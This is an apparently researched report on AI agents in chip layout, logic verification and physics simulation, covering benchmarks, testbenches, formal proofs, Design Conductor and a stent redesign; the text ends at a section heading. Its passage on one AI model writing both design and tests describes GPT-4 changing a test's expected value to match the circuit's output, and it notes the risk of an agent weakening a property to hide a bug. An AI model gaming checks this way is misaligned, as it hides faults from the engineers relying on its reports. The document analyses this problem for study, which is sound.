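| Novara | 97.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.5% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.3, with OpenCode | 80.0% | 69.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with DeepSeek's own agent software | 37.5% | 30.0% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

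Novara, which isn't one of the 13, belongs to Nova-Silicon, whose team built the benchmark. It produced only two more accepted layouts than GPT-6 Astra out of 120 attempts. The best general models now have little trouble with DRC and LVS on circuits like these. More of their layouts fail in simulation or have an impractical shape.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ICLayout-Bench*, also supply the circuit and ask for the layout. Their collection is larger, with 165 tasks and 13 manufacturing processes from 180 nanometres down to 3, although they ran their experiments on 40 of the tasks. A layout's score is

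100 × G × c₁^w₁ × c₂^w₂ × …

Here G is 1 if the layout passes every required check and 0 otherwise. Each c is the credit, from 0 to 1, for one goal such as speed or area, and the weights w add up to 1. In an amplifier task where area had a weight of 0.25, a layout that took up twice the target area but was otherwise perfect would score 100 × 0.5^0.25, or about 84. A layout with ideal size and speed but one DRC violation would score 0.

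Mean scores ranged from 4.22 to 80.26 on the 21 public tasks and from 1.43 to 67.01 on the 19 private ones. The private tasks use commercial tools and circuits from designs already prepared for manufacture, so the lower scores could reflect unfamiliar software, harder circuits or the lack of published solutions to learn from. More reasoning didn't reliably raise scores. GPT-6 Astra's public mean fell from 80.26 at medium effort to 77.23 at high effort. Five of seven models at high effort produced a valid layout for the amplifier. Of the other two, GLM-5.3 Flash failed DRC and LVS, while GPT-6 Luna passed both but failed during extraction of the wiring's electrical properties.

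OpenLayout is a team of five agents that draw on written advice from experienced engineers. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older than the leading models in the table. Li and colleagues tested it on ten digital circuits in a 28-nanometre process. Seven of the ten finished layouts had no DRC violations, while the three largest, each with more than 270,000 cells, had 19, 85 and 125. One of the seven missed its timing target, so six layouts passed both checks. Even those six could contain wrong connections, because OpenLayout doesn't yet run LVS.

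Li and colleagues' headline result is for a different set of tasks, which mostly involve writing correct commands for layout tools. They compare OpenLayout's 84.4% success rate within five tries with the model's 18.9% on the first try when used alone. OpenLayout's first-try rate is 80.0%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Why one repair means running every check again

The selector's two wires, A and B, are 20 nanometres too close. Moving B away from A fixes the violation but may bring B too close to the wire on its other side. The agent could instead send B on a detour, but the longer wire would have more resistance and capacitance, so its signal may arrive late. A buffer, a small amplifying circuit, would speed it up, but making room for one means moving other cells and their wires. If any of those wires ends up on the wrong via, the layout no longer matches its schematic. *PDAGENT-BENCH*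 (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes the same dependence on a larger scale. Early choices about where to put the blocks limit what placement can achieve, and both affect the clock, the routing and the late repairs.

OpenLayout's largest processor had 55 design rule violations after placement, 2 after the agents added the clock network and none after they optimised it. After routing it had 127, and a final optimisation fixed the timing but removed only two of them. Most of the 127 were probably new, since routing adds a huge number of wires that the earlier checks couldn't have covered. The clean result before routing was correct at the time but was little use for judging the routed design.

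Real violations are also harder to repair than artificial ones. When Liu and colleagues put simple faults into layouts, the best of eight models repaired 85.50% of the cases. The best rate was only 36.66% on violations that remained after ordinary design software had made its own repairs. Stronger models have appeared since, but the gap makes sense. Ordinary software has already fixed the easy violations, and the rest often remain because every obvious fix breaks something else.

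A repair can pass all the electrical checks but spoil the layout in another way. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, GPT-6 Astra tried to draw an oscillator with a folded resistor, but the resistor failed LVS because its length didn't match the schematic. The agent replaced it with a straight one, 203 micrometres long. The new layout passed DRC, LVS and simulation, but its aspect ratio was over 22, and the limit was 4. The same thing happened in all three attempts.

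Repair can still work. Among the runs in that benchmark that eventually passed the agent's own DRC, about 90% needed more than one try. But a pass applies only to the exact version checked. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, a survey of 115 AI systems for chip design, stress that teams need version records to tell whether a result still applies to the design they are delivering. An old timing report or waiver may refer to a layout that has since changed.

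Rerunning every check after every edit is slow. If one DRC run takes three hours, twenty repairs would need sixty hours of DRC alone. Engineers usually check only the changed area while they work, keep a copy of the last version that passed, and run the full set of checks at the end. In ICLayout-Bench, Li and colleagues freeze the submitted file and rerun the checks where the agent can't edit anything, so the layout they score is the one they checked.

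## How far can tests and proofs show that a chip's logic is right?

Layout checks assume a circuit's logic is correct, so they passed the heater's selector even though its schematic had two inputs swapped. To check the logic itself, engineers simulate the circuit or prove statements about it mathematically. Both methods compare the circuit with a reference, such as a list of expected outputs or a written property, and a pass is only as reliable as that comparison.

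### Testbenches and reference models

For a small circuit, an engineer can write a testbench's expected outputs by hand. For a larger one, engineers usually write a reference model, a separate program that describes the circuit's behaviour without the clock-by-clock detail. The testbench gives the circuit and the model the same inputs, and a component called the scoreboard compares their outputs.

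This works especially well for processors that follow a public standard. RISC-V, for example, is a free standard that defines a set of instructions and what each must do, and Spike is a widely used program that simulates it. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification* describes a typical setup in which a generator writes random sequences of instructions, the processor's RTL code and a simulator such as Spike both run them, and software compares their results after every instruction. Random sequences test combinations that engineers are unlikely to think of. Spike and the processor are also unlikely to contain the same mistake, because different people designed them.

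Nobody can try every input, though, even for circuits that take smaller numbers than the earlier 64-bit example. A 32-bit multiplier has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A simple multiplier's output depends only on its current inputs, but a processor's behaviour also depends on earlier ones, so engineers would have to try every sequence of inputs.

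Engineers use coverage to decide when to stop testing. Line coverage is the share of the code's lines that ran during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of the paths out of its either/or choices that the tests took. Functional coverage counts situations from a list that engineers write, such as a full buffer during an interrupt. Leaving a situation untested doesn't lower the score if it isn't on the list. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the testbench compared the right things. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single coverage measure can establish that verification is complete.

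Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, found a gap in the mature test suite of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. One of the chip's blocks produces regular electrical pulses. The block's scoreboard, the part of the test that compares actual output with expected output, silently discards any pulse whose period differs from the expected one, so the tests pass even when a bug changes the period.

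To see how many bugs could get through, the team had a language model insert 564 one-line changes into four OpenTitan blocks and ran the project's own functional tests. 241 of the changes passed every test, but this overstates the problem because some were duplicates, some didn't affect the circuit's behaviour, and some had effects that the tests never triggered. Removing these and a few that the tools couldn't handle left 68 changes that altered the circuit's behaviour during the tests without causing a failure. At least 41 of the 68 broke a written requirement. The team ran each test with only one random seed, while OpenTitan normally uses more, so a fuller run might have caught some of the 68.

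### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, so a billion random tests would have had roughly a 10% chance of finding an error. Intel offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million.

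The Pentium divided much as people do on paper, finding the answer one digit at a time. At each step it looked up a digit between −2 and 2 in a table, subtracted that many times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied the result by 4. The method works only if the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor. At that limit the correct digit is 2, because subtracting twice the divisor leaves 2/3 of it, and multiplying by 4 gives 8/3 again. Five table entries near the limit held 0 instead of 2. With a 0, the remainder grows from 8/3 to 32/3 of the divisor, and later steps can't correct the error.

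A proof handles this much better than random testing. If the remainder starts within the limit, and every table entry keeps it there for one more step, then it always stays within the limit and every division comes out right, including for pairs of numbers that nobody has tried. The engineer needs to examine only the table, which is small.

Chip makers invested heavily in such proofs afterwards. AMD commissioned a machine-checked proof of the division procedure for its K5 processor. By the late 2000s, Intel was using formal verification as the main check on the part of its Core i7 processors that performs calculations, replacing much of the usual testing. Arithmetic suits formal verification because mathematics defines the correct answer. There is rarely such an agreed specification for other behavior, such as how a chip should respond to a full buffer.

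### How formal tools work

Today, engineers usually write the property as an assertion and leave the proof to software. For an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several units may use a shared connection, one assertion might be that it never grants access to two units at once. The software looks for any sequence of inputs that leads from the circuit's starting state to a violation. It may prove that no such sequence exists, find one and report the inputs for each clock cycle as a counterexample, or run out of time before doing either.

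Proof tools often run out of time on large designs. A circuit with *n* bits of memory can have up to 2ⁿ states, and the main registers of a small RISC-V processor alone hold 992 bits. The tools reason about huge groups of states together, but they still fail on some circuits, and multipliers are notoriously hard. Engineers therefore tend to use proofs on smaller blocks and simulation on the whole chip.

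Formal tools are very good at finding rare faults. RISC-V International quotes a verification manager at Silicon Labs on bugs that one tool found in an open-source processor. The bugs appeared only with a rare combination of instructions, memory delays and settings, and random tests would have needed a large investment to find them. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* reports bugs in processors that had already been through verification and tape-out. The paper comes from Axiomise, which makes the proof kit and so had a strong reason to publicise these bugs. Even if Axiomise chose its best examples, they show that ordinary testing had missed real faults.

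A formal proof covers only the properties someone stated. For example, an arbiter that never grants access to any unit passes the assertion above, because it never grants access to two units at once. An engineer can add the property that every request must succeed within 20 clock cycles, which the broken arbiter fails. But the list of properties is itself a specification, and no proof can show that it is complete. It may still omit, for example, what should happen if a unit withdraws its request halfway through.

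### VerCore

An AI agent can use these checks too. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from the company Verkor, describes how the company's agent used them to take VerCore, a small RISC-V processor, from a 219-word specification to a layout file in 12 hours without human help.

The agent began by writing and reviewing a design proposal. It then wrote the code and a testbench for each part, and fixed the part until it passed. Next it put the parts together, ran test programs on both VerCore and Spike, and compared their registers and memory operations. The specification required it to use Spike for this comparison.

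One comparison failed on the third value that VerCore wrote to a register. Spike put hexadecimal 3224 in register 2, while VerCore put 300c in register 5. The agent converted the simulation's record of 403 signals into a table and wrote a short program to search it. VerCore fetches new instructions before earlier ones finish, so it had already fetched the instruction after a jump in the test program. It should have discarded that instruction but ran it instead. The agent traced the fault to the logic that discards instructions, fixed it and reran the tests.

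The design proposal correctly specified that a jump should discard the instructions behind it, but the code implemented this incorrectly. Even a perfect review of the proposal would have missed the bug. Spike exposed the bug because it provided the right answer independently of the proposal and the code.

The comparison with Spike checks what each instruction does but not how fast it runs, so a slow processor can still match perfectly. The specification also required an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without that limit, according to Krishna and colleagues, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at handling branches (points where a program may jump) and at passing a result straight to the next instruction. With the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and worked until it met the target. The specification also asked for the highest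 possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test, but apparently this general request for speed didn't have the same effect as a number the agent could check.

A high clock speed wouldn't have made up for a poor cycle count. A processor runs about 990 million instructions a second at 1.48 GHz and 1.5 cycles per instruction, but 800 million at 1.6 GHz and 2 cycles.

VerCore's estimated speed is 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz in its specification. The team stopped the agent after it had used a certain amount of computing, so a longer run might have come closer. The estimate comes from design software using ASAP7, a research process kit that doesn't match any factory's real process, and nobody has manufactured VerCore. The paper's title calls it "Linux-capable", but the tests the paper describes were small programs such as CoreMark, and it reports no attempt to start Linux. Krishna and colleagues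 expect that experienced human architects will have to keep guiding such systems.

### Design Conductor 2.0

The second version of the agent writes its own specifications. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the team rebuilt the software around newer language models and gave it larger jobs. The largest was VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, Google's method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it generates text. The agent received about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version. It worked out the architecture, wrote and tested the code, and fitted the design to an FPGA in about 80 hours.

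Some engineers objected that VerCore was an easy task because the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. Krishna and colleagues call that objection specious, but VerTQ is a better answer because they know of no earlier TurboQuant hardware that the agent could have copied.

The agent still had something outside its own work to compare each design with.

| Design | What the agent compared it with | Amount of testing |
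|---|---|---|
| VerTQ | Software versions of the calculations, with data from a real language model | All 36 layers of the model, on a text of 64 tokens |
| Encryption circuit | An established encryption library and official test cases | About 100,000 random cases |
| Adder for decimal-point numbers | A model based on a standard numerical library | 918,000 cases |
| New feature for a network switch | Detailed instructions from the user, plus the switch's existing tests | About 23,000 packets |

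The adder takes two 32-bit numbers, like the multiplier above, so the agent's 918,000 cases covered only about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs. The agent included deliberately awkward numbers as well as random ones, which makes the sample better than its size suggests. The VerTQ team simulated no more than 64 tokens because it didn't have enough servers. Language models often work with texts of many thousands of tokens, so an error that builds up over a long text could have gone unnoticed.

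VerTQ was also harder to compare with its reference than VerCore. A processor's registers should match Spike's exactly, but VerTQ saves space by using less precise arithmetic than the software, so its answers differ slightly even when it works as intended. The agent had to trace each difference to its cause. Most were acceptable rounding, but one came from a faulty formula in the unit that calculates exponentials, which the agent replaced with a more accurate one. Work like this requires the agent to judge how large a difference is harmless, and a limit set too high can hide a fault. The Pentium's wrong answer above was off by about 0.006%, which is less than the roughly 0.05% that ordinary rounding can reach in VerTQ's 16-bit numbers.

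An agent that writes its own specification can start from a rough idea, but it may also misunderstand the user when writing it. The agent can then build the wrong design and test it against the same mistaken requirement. Only the user can catch that reliably, and Krishna and colleagues say human review has become the main bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the key limits on power, speed and area beforehand.

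Checking a chip's logic is harder when the architecture is new. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, a processor with only pre-silicon results so far. VerCore could use Spike as its reference model because thousands of people already use RISC-V. If an architecture is really new, its designers probably have to write the reference model themselves or have an AI write it.

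### When one model writes both the design and its tests

Suppose a specification says an alarm should sound "after three warnings". The author means the third warning, but a language model designs a circuit that sounds the alarm on the fourth. If the same model writes the tests, they will probably check for the alarm on the fourth warning too. The circuit will then pass, coverage can reach 100%, and more tests by the same model are unlikely to reveal the error. Cadence already sells an agent that it says carries out both design and verification on its own, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*.

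An early study followed this problem through to fabricated chips. In *Evaluating LLMs for Hardware Design and Test*, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to design eight small circuits and write a testbench for each, three times over. They ran the experiments in spring 2023, with models much weaker than today's. Of the 24 attempts with GPT-4, 22 ended with a design that passed the tests GPT-4 had written for it. The team then checked those designs by hand and found that two, both electronic dice, broke the specification. One rolled a 2 and then a 1 every time after that, whichever die the user chose.

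In one of GPT-4's testbenches, the expected output was 10000000, but the simulation gave 01111111. When the team passed on the error message and asked for a fix, GPT-4 replaced the expected value with the one the circuit had produced. The circuit happened to be right, but the repair is worrying because it would also have made a faulty circuit pass.

The team had one set of the circuits manufactured through Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one chip. Every circuit behaved as it had in simulation, including the dice circuit that kept rolling 1, a fault that the tests had accepted. Agreement between silicon and simulation is good evidence that the chip was manufactured correctly, but it does not show whether the simulated design was the one people wanted.

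Researchers have tried several ways to make the tests more independent. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs (2026)* describes a system that writes its tests from the specification without looking at the generated design. This prevents the kind of copying that GPT-4 did, but not the mistake with the alarm, because the same model may misread the same sentence twice.

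Xu and colleagues' CorrectBench has a model write several imperfect designs from one specification and uses them to check the testbench. If the testbench rejects almost all of the designs in one situation, the testbench is probably at fault. This should work well for random slips, which differ from one attempt to the next, but less well when the specification contains an ambiguous sentence that the model tends to read the same way each time.

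In *AgentDV*, Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that an error in an AI-written reference model can let a test pass wrongly. Their system therefore takes some of the expected values from a file that engineers have already written to describe the behaviour of the chip's control registers. Ordinary software turns that file into checks, and the language model adds tests for other features. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 80.9% of the runnable tests passed on designs assumed to be correct, so many of the failures were presumably false alarms. The tests covered an average of 74.5% of the code's lines. The engineers' file lists the available settings and their starting values but contains much less about what the circuit should do with them, so the most dependable checks are on the simplest behaviour.

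### AI-written proofs

A formal proof tool works independently of the language model, so it doesn't repeat the model's misunderstandings, but somebody has to write the properties it proves. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, show what can happen when a language model writes them from the code. They put an error in the carry logic of an adder for 4-bit numbers. Each position should carry a 1 to the next if at least two of its three inputs (the two digits being added and the incoming carry) are 1. The faulty version ignores the incoming carry and carries a 1 only if both digits are 1, so it calculates 3 + 1 as 0.

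A language model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty code, but only 5 held when Mali and Karfa checked them against a correct adder. The other 9 described the faulty circuit or were mistaken in some other way. A tool can prove an assertion that describes a bug if the code being checked contains that bug.

Most recent systems write assertions from the specification. Mali and Karfa tested how well this works when the specification is vague. They had a model rewrite an adder's specification in two versions, one moderately ambiguous and one very ambiguous, and then write assertions from each. The formal tool proved all 23 assertions, but the 15 from the moderately ambiguous version covered only 15.9% of the design, and the 8 from the very ambiguous version covered 7.5%. A manager who saw only that every property had been proved would not know how little of the design the proofs covered.

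An assertion can be proved true without showing anything useful about the circuit. Suppose a buffer can hold only 16 items, and an assertion says that whenever it contains 20, it must refuse new ones. The assertion is true because the buffer never contains 20, so proving it doesn't show what the circuit does when full. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. In four sets of AI-written assertions for two designs, Mali and Karfa found that between 22% and 33% were vacuous, often because they mentioned signals that didn't exist in the circuit. Engineers usually guard against this by using the tool to check whether the condition can ever occur. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification (2026)* describes a proof system with built-in checks on whether an assertion is meaningful.

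AI agents can also learn to write better proofs by experimenting. In *DUET*, Smith, Adhikary and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 ten properties of an arbiter to prove. Working from the code and the formal tool's reports, it proved three and produced one vacuous proof. When it could also run simulations and replay counterexamples, it proved six, including the one it had previously proved only vacuously. The experiment used only one small circuit and one attempt per property.

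The properties in *DUET* came from a summary that the agent wrote by reading the circuit's code. One property was that the arbiter must never grant access to a unit that isn't requesting it in the same cycle. The tool found counterexamples, and the agent concluded that the property was wrong and needed refining. Smith and colleagues agree with the agent in this case. But a counterexample looks the same when the circuit is wrong, and weakening the property would then hide the bug, much as GPT-4 hid any possible error by copying the circuit's output into the test.

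A proof can't show that a chip's logic is right if the specification contradicts itself. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement (2026)* describes a system that proves every design satisfies a formal contract, a precise statement of what the circuit must do. On benchmark problems with contradictory descriptions, all five of its designs satisfied their contracts but failed the benchmark's tests.

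The most promising results come from keeping the sources of evidence separate. To look for the 68 bugs inserted in OpenTitan, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the chip's documentation and a record of its signals during tests that had passed. The model didn't see the code at this stage, so it couldn't mistake what the code did for what it should do. It noticed the effects of 55 of the bugs. A second step turned its observations into assertions, which a formal tool checked. This confirmed 41 bugs, while assertions written from the documentation without the test records found only 11.

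Most of the failures came in writing the assertions. Eighty-six of the 167 assertions that reached the formal tool were wrong, meaning they failed even on the original circuit. The team could discard these automatically because it had inserted the bugs itself and still had the original. A company checking a new chip has no such original to compare against, so an engineer would have to examine every failed assertion and decide whether the circuit or the assertion was wrong.

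A formal tool can prove that a chip's code and documentation disagree, but it can't always show which one is right. When the team ran the first step on the four original blocks, with no bugs inserted, Claude reported nine problems, and all nine were real disagreements between the documentation and the code. In one block, the documentation says that disabling a channel resets it at once, but in the code the channel stays active if it is partway through a pattern. Only somebody who knows what the channel is for can decide which one to change.

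## When can a physics simulation stand in for the real object?

A logic simulator compares ones and zeros, so each result is either right or wrong. A physics simulation gives an approximate number, such as a peak stress of 195 megapascals (MPa), and an engineer has to judge whether the value in the real part will be close enough to it.

### Three sources of error

A simulation can differ from the real object because it solves its equations only approximately (numerical error) or because the equations leave out something that affects the object (missing physics). The inputs can also be wrong, including the loads, supports and material properties.

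A simulation of a bracket that holds a pump could be wrong in three ways. Finite-element software uses a simple formula for how each small element of the bracket deforms, which causes numerical error. If the software assumes the steel always springs back, it won't show the bracket bending permanently. And if someone enters a mass of 20 kg for a 30 kg pump, the calculated stresses will be a third too low.

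Smaller elements reduce a simulation's numerical error but don't correct wrong material properties. *PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes AI agents that set up heat simulations from plain-language requests. The team first tested the solver on three problems with known exact answers. It solved one almost perfectly, and halving the element size cut the error on the other two to about a quarter, as theory predicts. The team then requested simulations of three invented materials whose properties existed only in the system's database. The agents scored 1.00 for using the right properties when they had the database, but 0.34 when they didn't and made properties up, although the solver was just as accurate.

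A wrong material property can easily matter more than the mesh, the network of elements that represents the object in the simulation. Stainless steel conducts heat about a third as well as ordinary carbon steel. If an agent uses the carbon steel value for a stainless plate, the calculated temperature difference across the plate will be about a third of the real one for the same heat flow, and a finer mesh will not correct the error.

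A simulation with a wrong input, such as the wrong air density, will usually finish without an error message. A completed run shows only that the software found a solution to the equations it received. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Engineering.ai* that their agents simulated more than 400 drone-wing configurations without a failed mesh or a solver problem, "validating that the framework is trustworthy", but this result doesn't show that the inputs were correct.

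### Making the mesh finer

Suppose an engineer simulates the bracket three times, halving the element size each time, and gets peak stresses of 180, 195 and 200 MPa. The first halving raised the stress by 15 MPa and the second by 5, a third as much. If every further halving adds a third of the previous rise, the stress approaches

200 + 5/3 + 5/9 + 5/27 + … = 200 + 5/(3 − 1) = 202.5 MPa

The stress computed on the finest mesh is therefore about 1% too low, and on the coarsest about 11% too low. If the limit is 201 MPa, the bracket passes on all three meshes even though its extrapolated stress is over the limit.

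The extrapolation assumes that the rises keep shrinking at the same rate, which the engineer can't confirm from three meshes. If the assumption holds, a fourth mesh should give about 201.7 MPa. If it gives 204 MPa, the engineer shouldn't trust the extrapolated value of 202.5 MPa. One common convention allows for this uncertainty by multiplying the estimated remaining error by 1.25, which here gives a margin of about 3.1 MPa around the result from the finest mesh.

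A coarse mesh can also make an automatically generated design look better than it is. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) ran Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes parts, on an example bundled with it, a plate with a hole. On Tosca's mesh, which had 16 elements along a quarter of the hole's edge, the best design had a peak stress of 95.5 MPa. The same design's peak stress was 109.4 MPa with 96 elements and 111.4 MPa with twice as many, because Tosca had made a sharp step in the edge that its own elements were too large to resolve. The design was still a big improvement on the original round hole, which had a peak stress of 171.6 MPa on the 96-element mesh.

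### A corner that never settles

Sometimes the calculated peak stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. The usual example is an L-shaped bracket with a perfectly sharp, right-angled inner corner. In the standard model of an elastic material, the stress near this corner is proportional to r^−0.456, where r is the distance from the corner, so it has no upper limit. Each halving of the element size raises the calculated peak by about 37%.

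If the first mesh gives 180 MPa, the next three give about 247, 338 and 464. With a limit of 200 MPa, the same bracket passes on the first mesh and fails on the second. The extrapolation formula does not help, because it gives roughly 0 MPa when applied to the first three values.

The stress in the real bracket is finite because its corner is slightly rounded and the metal yields where the stress is highest. The engineer should therefore include the rounding in the model, or use a material model that allows permanent deformation, and then refine the mesh again. If the model keeps the sharp corner and an elastic material, an AI agent that refines the mesh until the peak stress stops changing would never finish, and an agent that always uses the same mesh would report a peak stress that depends mostly on the element size.

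### Deciding what to simulate

Engineers also have to decide how people will use an object, where to hold it in the simulation and how hard to push. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) gave those decisions to an AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5. Given a few words such as "a park bench", the agent obtained a three-dimensional shape, chose the supports, loads and materials, and ran the simulation. For the bench, it fixed the four feet and loaded the seat and backrest. Across 50 objects, the work took an average of 6.5 minutes and cost about $1.30 per object.

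Luo and colleagues compared the results with conventional finite-element simulations of 47 of the objects. The conventional meshing software rejected the other three because their surfaces intersected themselves. For a typical object, the calculated movements differed by 4.6–6.6%, or 2.7–3.0% on a finer grid. The differences rose to 16–19%, or about 8% on the finer grid, when the measure also included how sharply the movement changes from place to place. These local changes determine the strain, which an engineer needs to know to predict whether a part will break. Objects with thin walls, narrow gaps or small supports tended to have the largest differences.

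Because both simulations of each object used the same supports and loads, this comparison couldn't reveal a misplaced load. To check those choices, Luo and colleagues used two panels of AI reviewers, one running Claude Fable 5.1 and the other GPT-6 Astra. Both panels gave high grades to the supports and loads for 24 of the 50 objects, and to the materials for 19. But agreement between the panels was weak, at 0.19 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No human experts evaluated the simulations, so nobody knows which panel was more accurate.

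The system has one useful safeguard against gross errors. Before the simulation, a script estimates the stress and deflection by treating the loaded part as a simple beam fixed at one end, and the agent later compares the simulation result with that estimate. The comparison could catch a units mistake that makes the load a thousand times too large. It wouldn't reveal that a bench that is safe to sit on breaks when someone jumps on it, because the solver doesn't model motion.

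A wrong load matters even more if software then optimizes the design for it. Luo and colleagues used their software to stiffen 17 of the objects. Under its load, a claw hammer then stored only 38% as much energy as before, which means it deformed much less. But this result applies to the load the agent chose, and the software treated objects made of several materials, like the hammer, as if they were made of one averaged material. If the agent simulated only a blow but the user pulls nails, the extra material may be in the wrong place.

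### How much evidence is enough

A simulation can be good enough for one decision but not for another. ASME V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, sets out a procedure based on this idea. A team first states the question it wants to answer and the simulation's exact role in answering it. It then rates the "model risk", which combines how strongly the decision depends on the simulation, compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

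A higher model risk calls for stronger evidence on points such as numerical error, input accuracy, agreement with experiments, and how closely those experiments resemble the intended use. The table applies this to a stent, a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open.

| Decision based on the simulation | Likely consequence of an error | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three designs to make and test first | A wasted prototype | A mesh check and correct rankings of a few known designs |
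| Which size to test, as the weakest of a range | A weaker size goes untested | Agreement with measurements on several sizes |
| Whether to skip a durability test | A stent breaks in a patient | Close agreement with durability tests on the same alloy and similar shapes, with the uncertainty worked out |

V&V 40 requires the team to choose and justify its own targets and doesn't set a universal pass mark, such as agreement within 5%. A company could therefore understate the risk to avoid an expensive test. For medical devices, a regulator can challenge the team's choice of targets.

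Using AI can raise model risk even if the simulation software stays the same. A team that used to simulate three designs and build two may now simulate hundreds and build one, so it relies more on the simulation. The AI may also propose shapes unlike any that engineers have measured, and these may fall outside the range where the model has been validated.

### A redesigned stent

Starostina and colleagues tested such a redesign on a magnesium stent. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but its alloys stretch much less before tearing than the alloys used in permanent stents. The stent has five rings of zigzag struts. When a doctor expands it with a balloon, the metal strains most at the bends, called crowns.

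OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to reduce the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's 60 crowns, which is the strain that only six of them exceed. The expanded stent had to stay about as wide inside as the original, use no more metal, and shorten by no more than a small tolerance. GPT-6 Astra could set about 1,650 values in the CAD model and was allowed 15 simulations, including one of the original. Other software built, simulated and scored each design, so the AI couldn't change the test.

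Of GPT-6 Astra's first three proposals, one lengthened the straight legs between the crowns, which cut the score by 15% but left the expanded stent too narrow. Another narrowed the crowns' tips less and shortened the legs, which made the score worse. The third reshaped the edges of every crown, which cut the score by 24%, but the stent shortened slightly too much. GPT-6 Astra then combined the new edges with longer legs, and its thirteenth design met every limit with a score 32% below the original's. The AI calls cost $19.

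The search was less detailed than the number of values suggests. GPT-6 Astra set 1,263 of the values at least once, but it usually gave whole families of crowns the same shape, so most of the designs take only 27 to 40 numbers to describe.

Numerical error can't explain GPT-6 Astra's 32% improvement. When the team rebuilt four designs with struts 0.001 mm thinner, their scores changed by at most 0.003, compared with an improvement of 0.052. All four scored slightly worse, perhaps because picking the best of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. The final design's inner diameter cleared its limit by only 0.003 mm, less than the roughly 0.005 mm that a rebuild typically shifts it, but the rebuilt version still passed.

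Missing physics is the bigger worry. To keep each run to about two hours, Starostina and colleagues used a model that starts with the stent as the laser cut it. The model omits the gradual damage to the metal and also crimping, which squeezes the stent onto the balloon and bends the crowns the opposite way from expansion. An independent model that includes both took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 for one of GPT-6 Astra's designs.

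The team ran only an earlier design through that fuller model. This design had scored 25% better than the original in the short simulation.

| Result in the fuller model | Original | GPT-6 Astra's earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strains | – | 14% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot, fully expanded | – | 63% lower |
| Stent diameter when the worst spot begins to fail | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
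| Share of metal past the damage threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Force needed for crimping | – | About 16% higher |

The strain improvement fell from 25% to 14%, but crimping may not be the only reason. The fuller model also used a different magnesium alloy, because the detailed damage data were for that alloy. Nobody can tell from these runs how much each change contributed.

The new design spreads the strain over more of the metal, which explains how the worst damage could fall while the share of damaged metal rose. The fall in the worst damage probably matters more for whether a crack starts. But GPT-6 Astra's target measured only the most strained crowns, so it could not detect the wider damage. A simulation without crimping also could not show that the stent would need more force to crimp, or that neighbouring crowns would touch when the stent was fully squeezed.

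The final design, with the 32% improvement, was not simulated with the fuller model. Its legs are a fifth longer than the original's, so it could behave differently from the earlier design when crimped. Starostina and colleagues don't report manufacturing either design. GPT-6 Astra's closing summary described the results as "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation" and listed a finer mesh among the further checks to run.

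### Where Tosca's strain went

Starostina and colleagues also ran Tosca on the original stent for 15 simulations. Tosca reduced its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, by as much as 39%. But the crown-strain score improved by only 10%, at the third simulation, and then got worse.

Strain had concentrated in small fixed patches beside the links and supports, which Tosca's target didn't cover. One element there reached a strain of 0.47, but the measurements of the alloy ended at about 0.18. The software kept calculating beyond that point by holding the stress constant, so even a stress reading from the patches couldn't have shown how far the strain had risen.

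This doesn't prove Tosca is a poor tool for stents. Tosca reached a score 20% below the original design's when it started from a quick redesign by GPT-6 Astra. Starostina and colleagues also say an expert might get a better result from the original design by using different settings.

### When an AI receives or writes a wrong simulation

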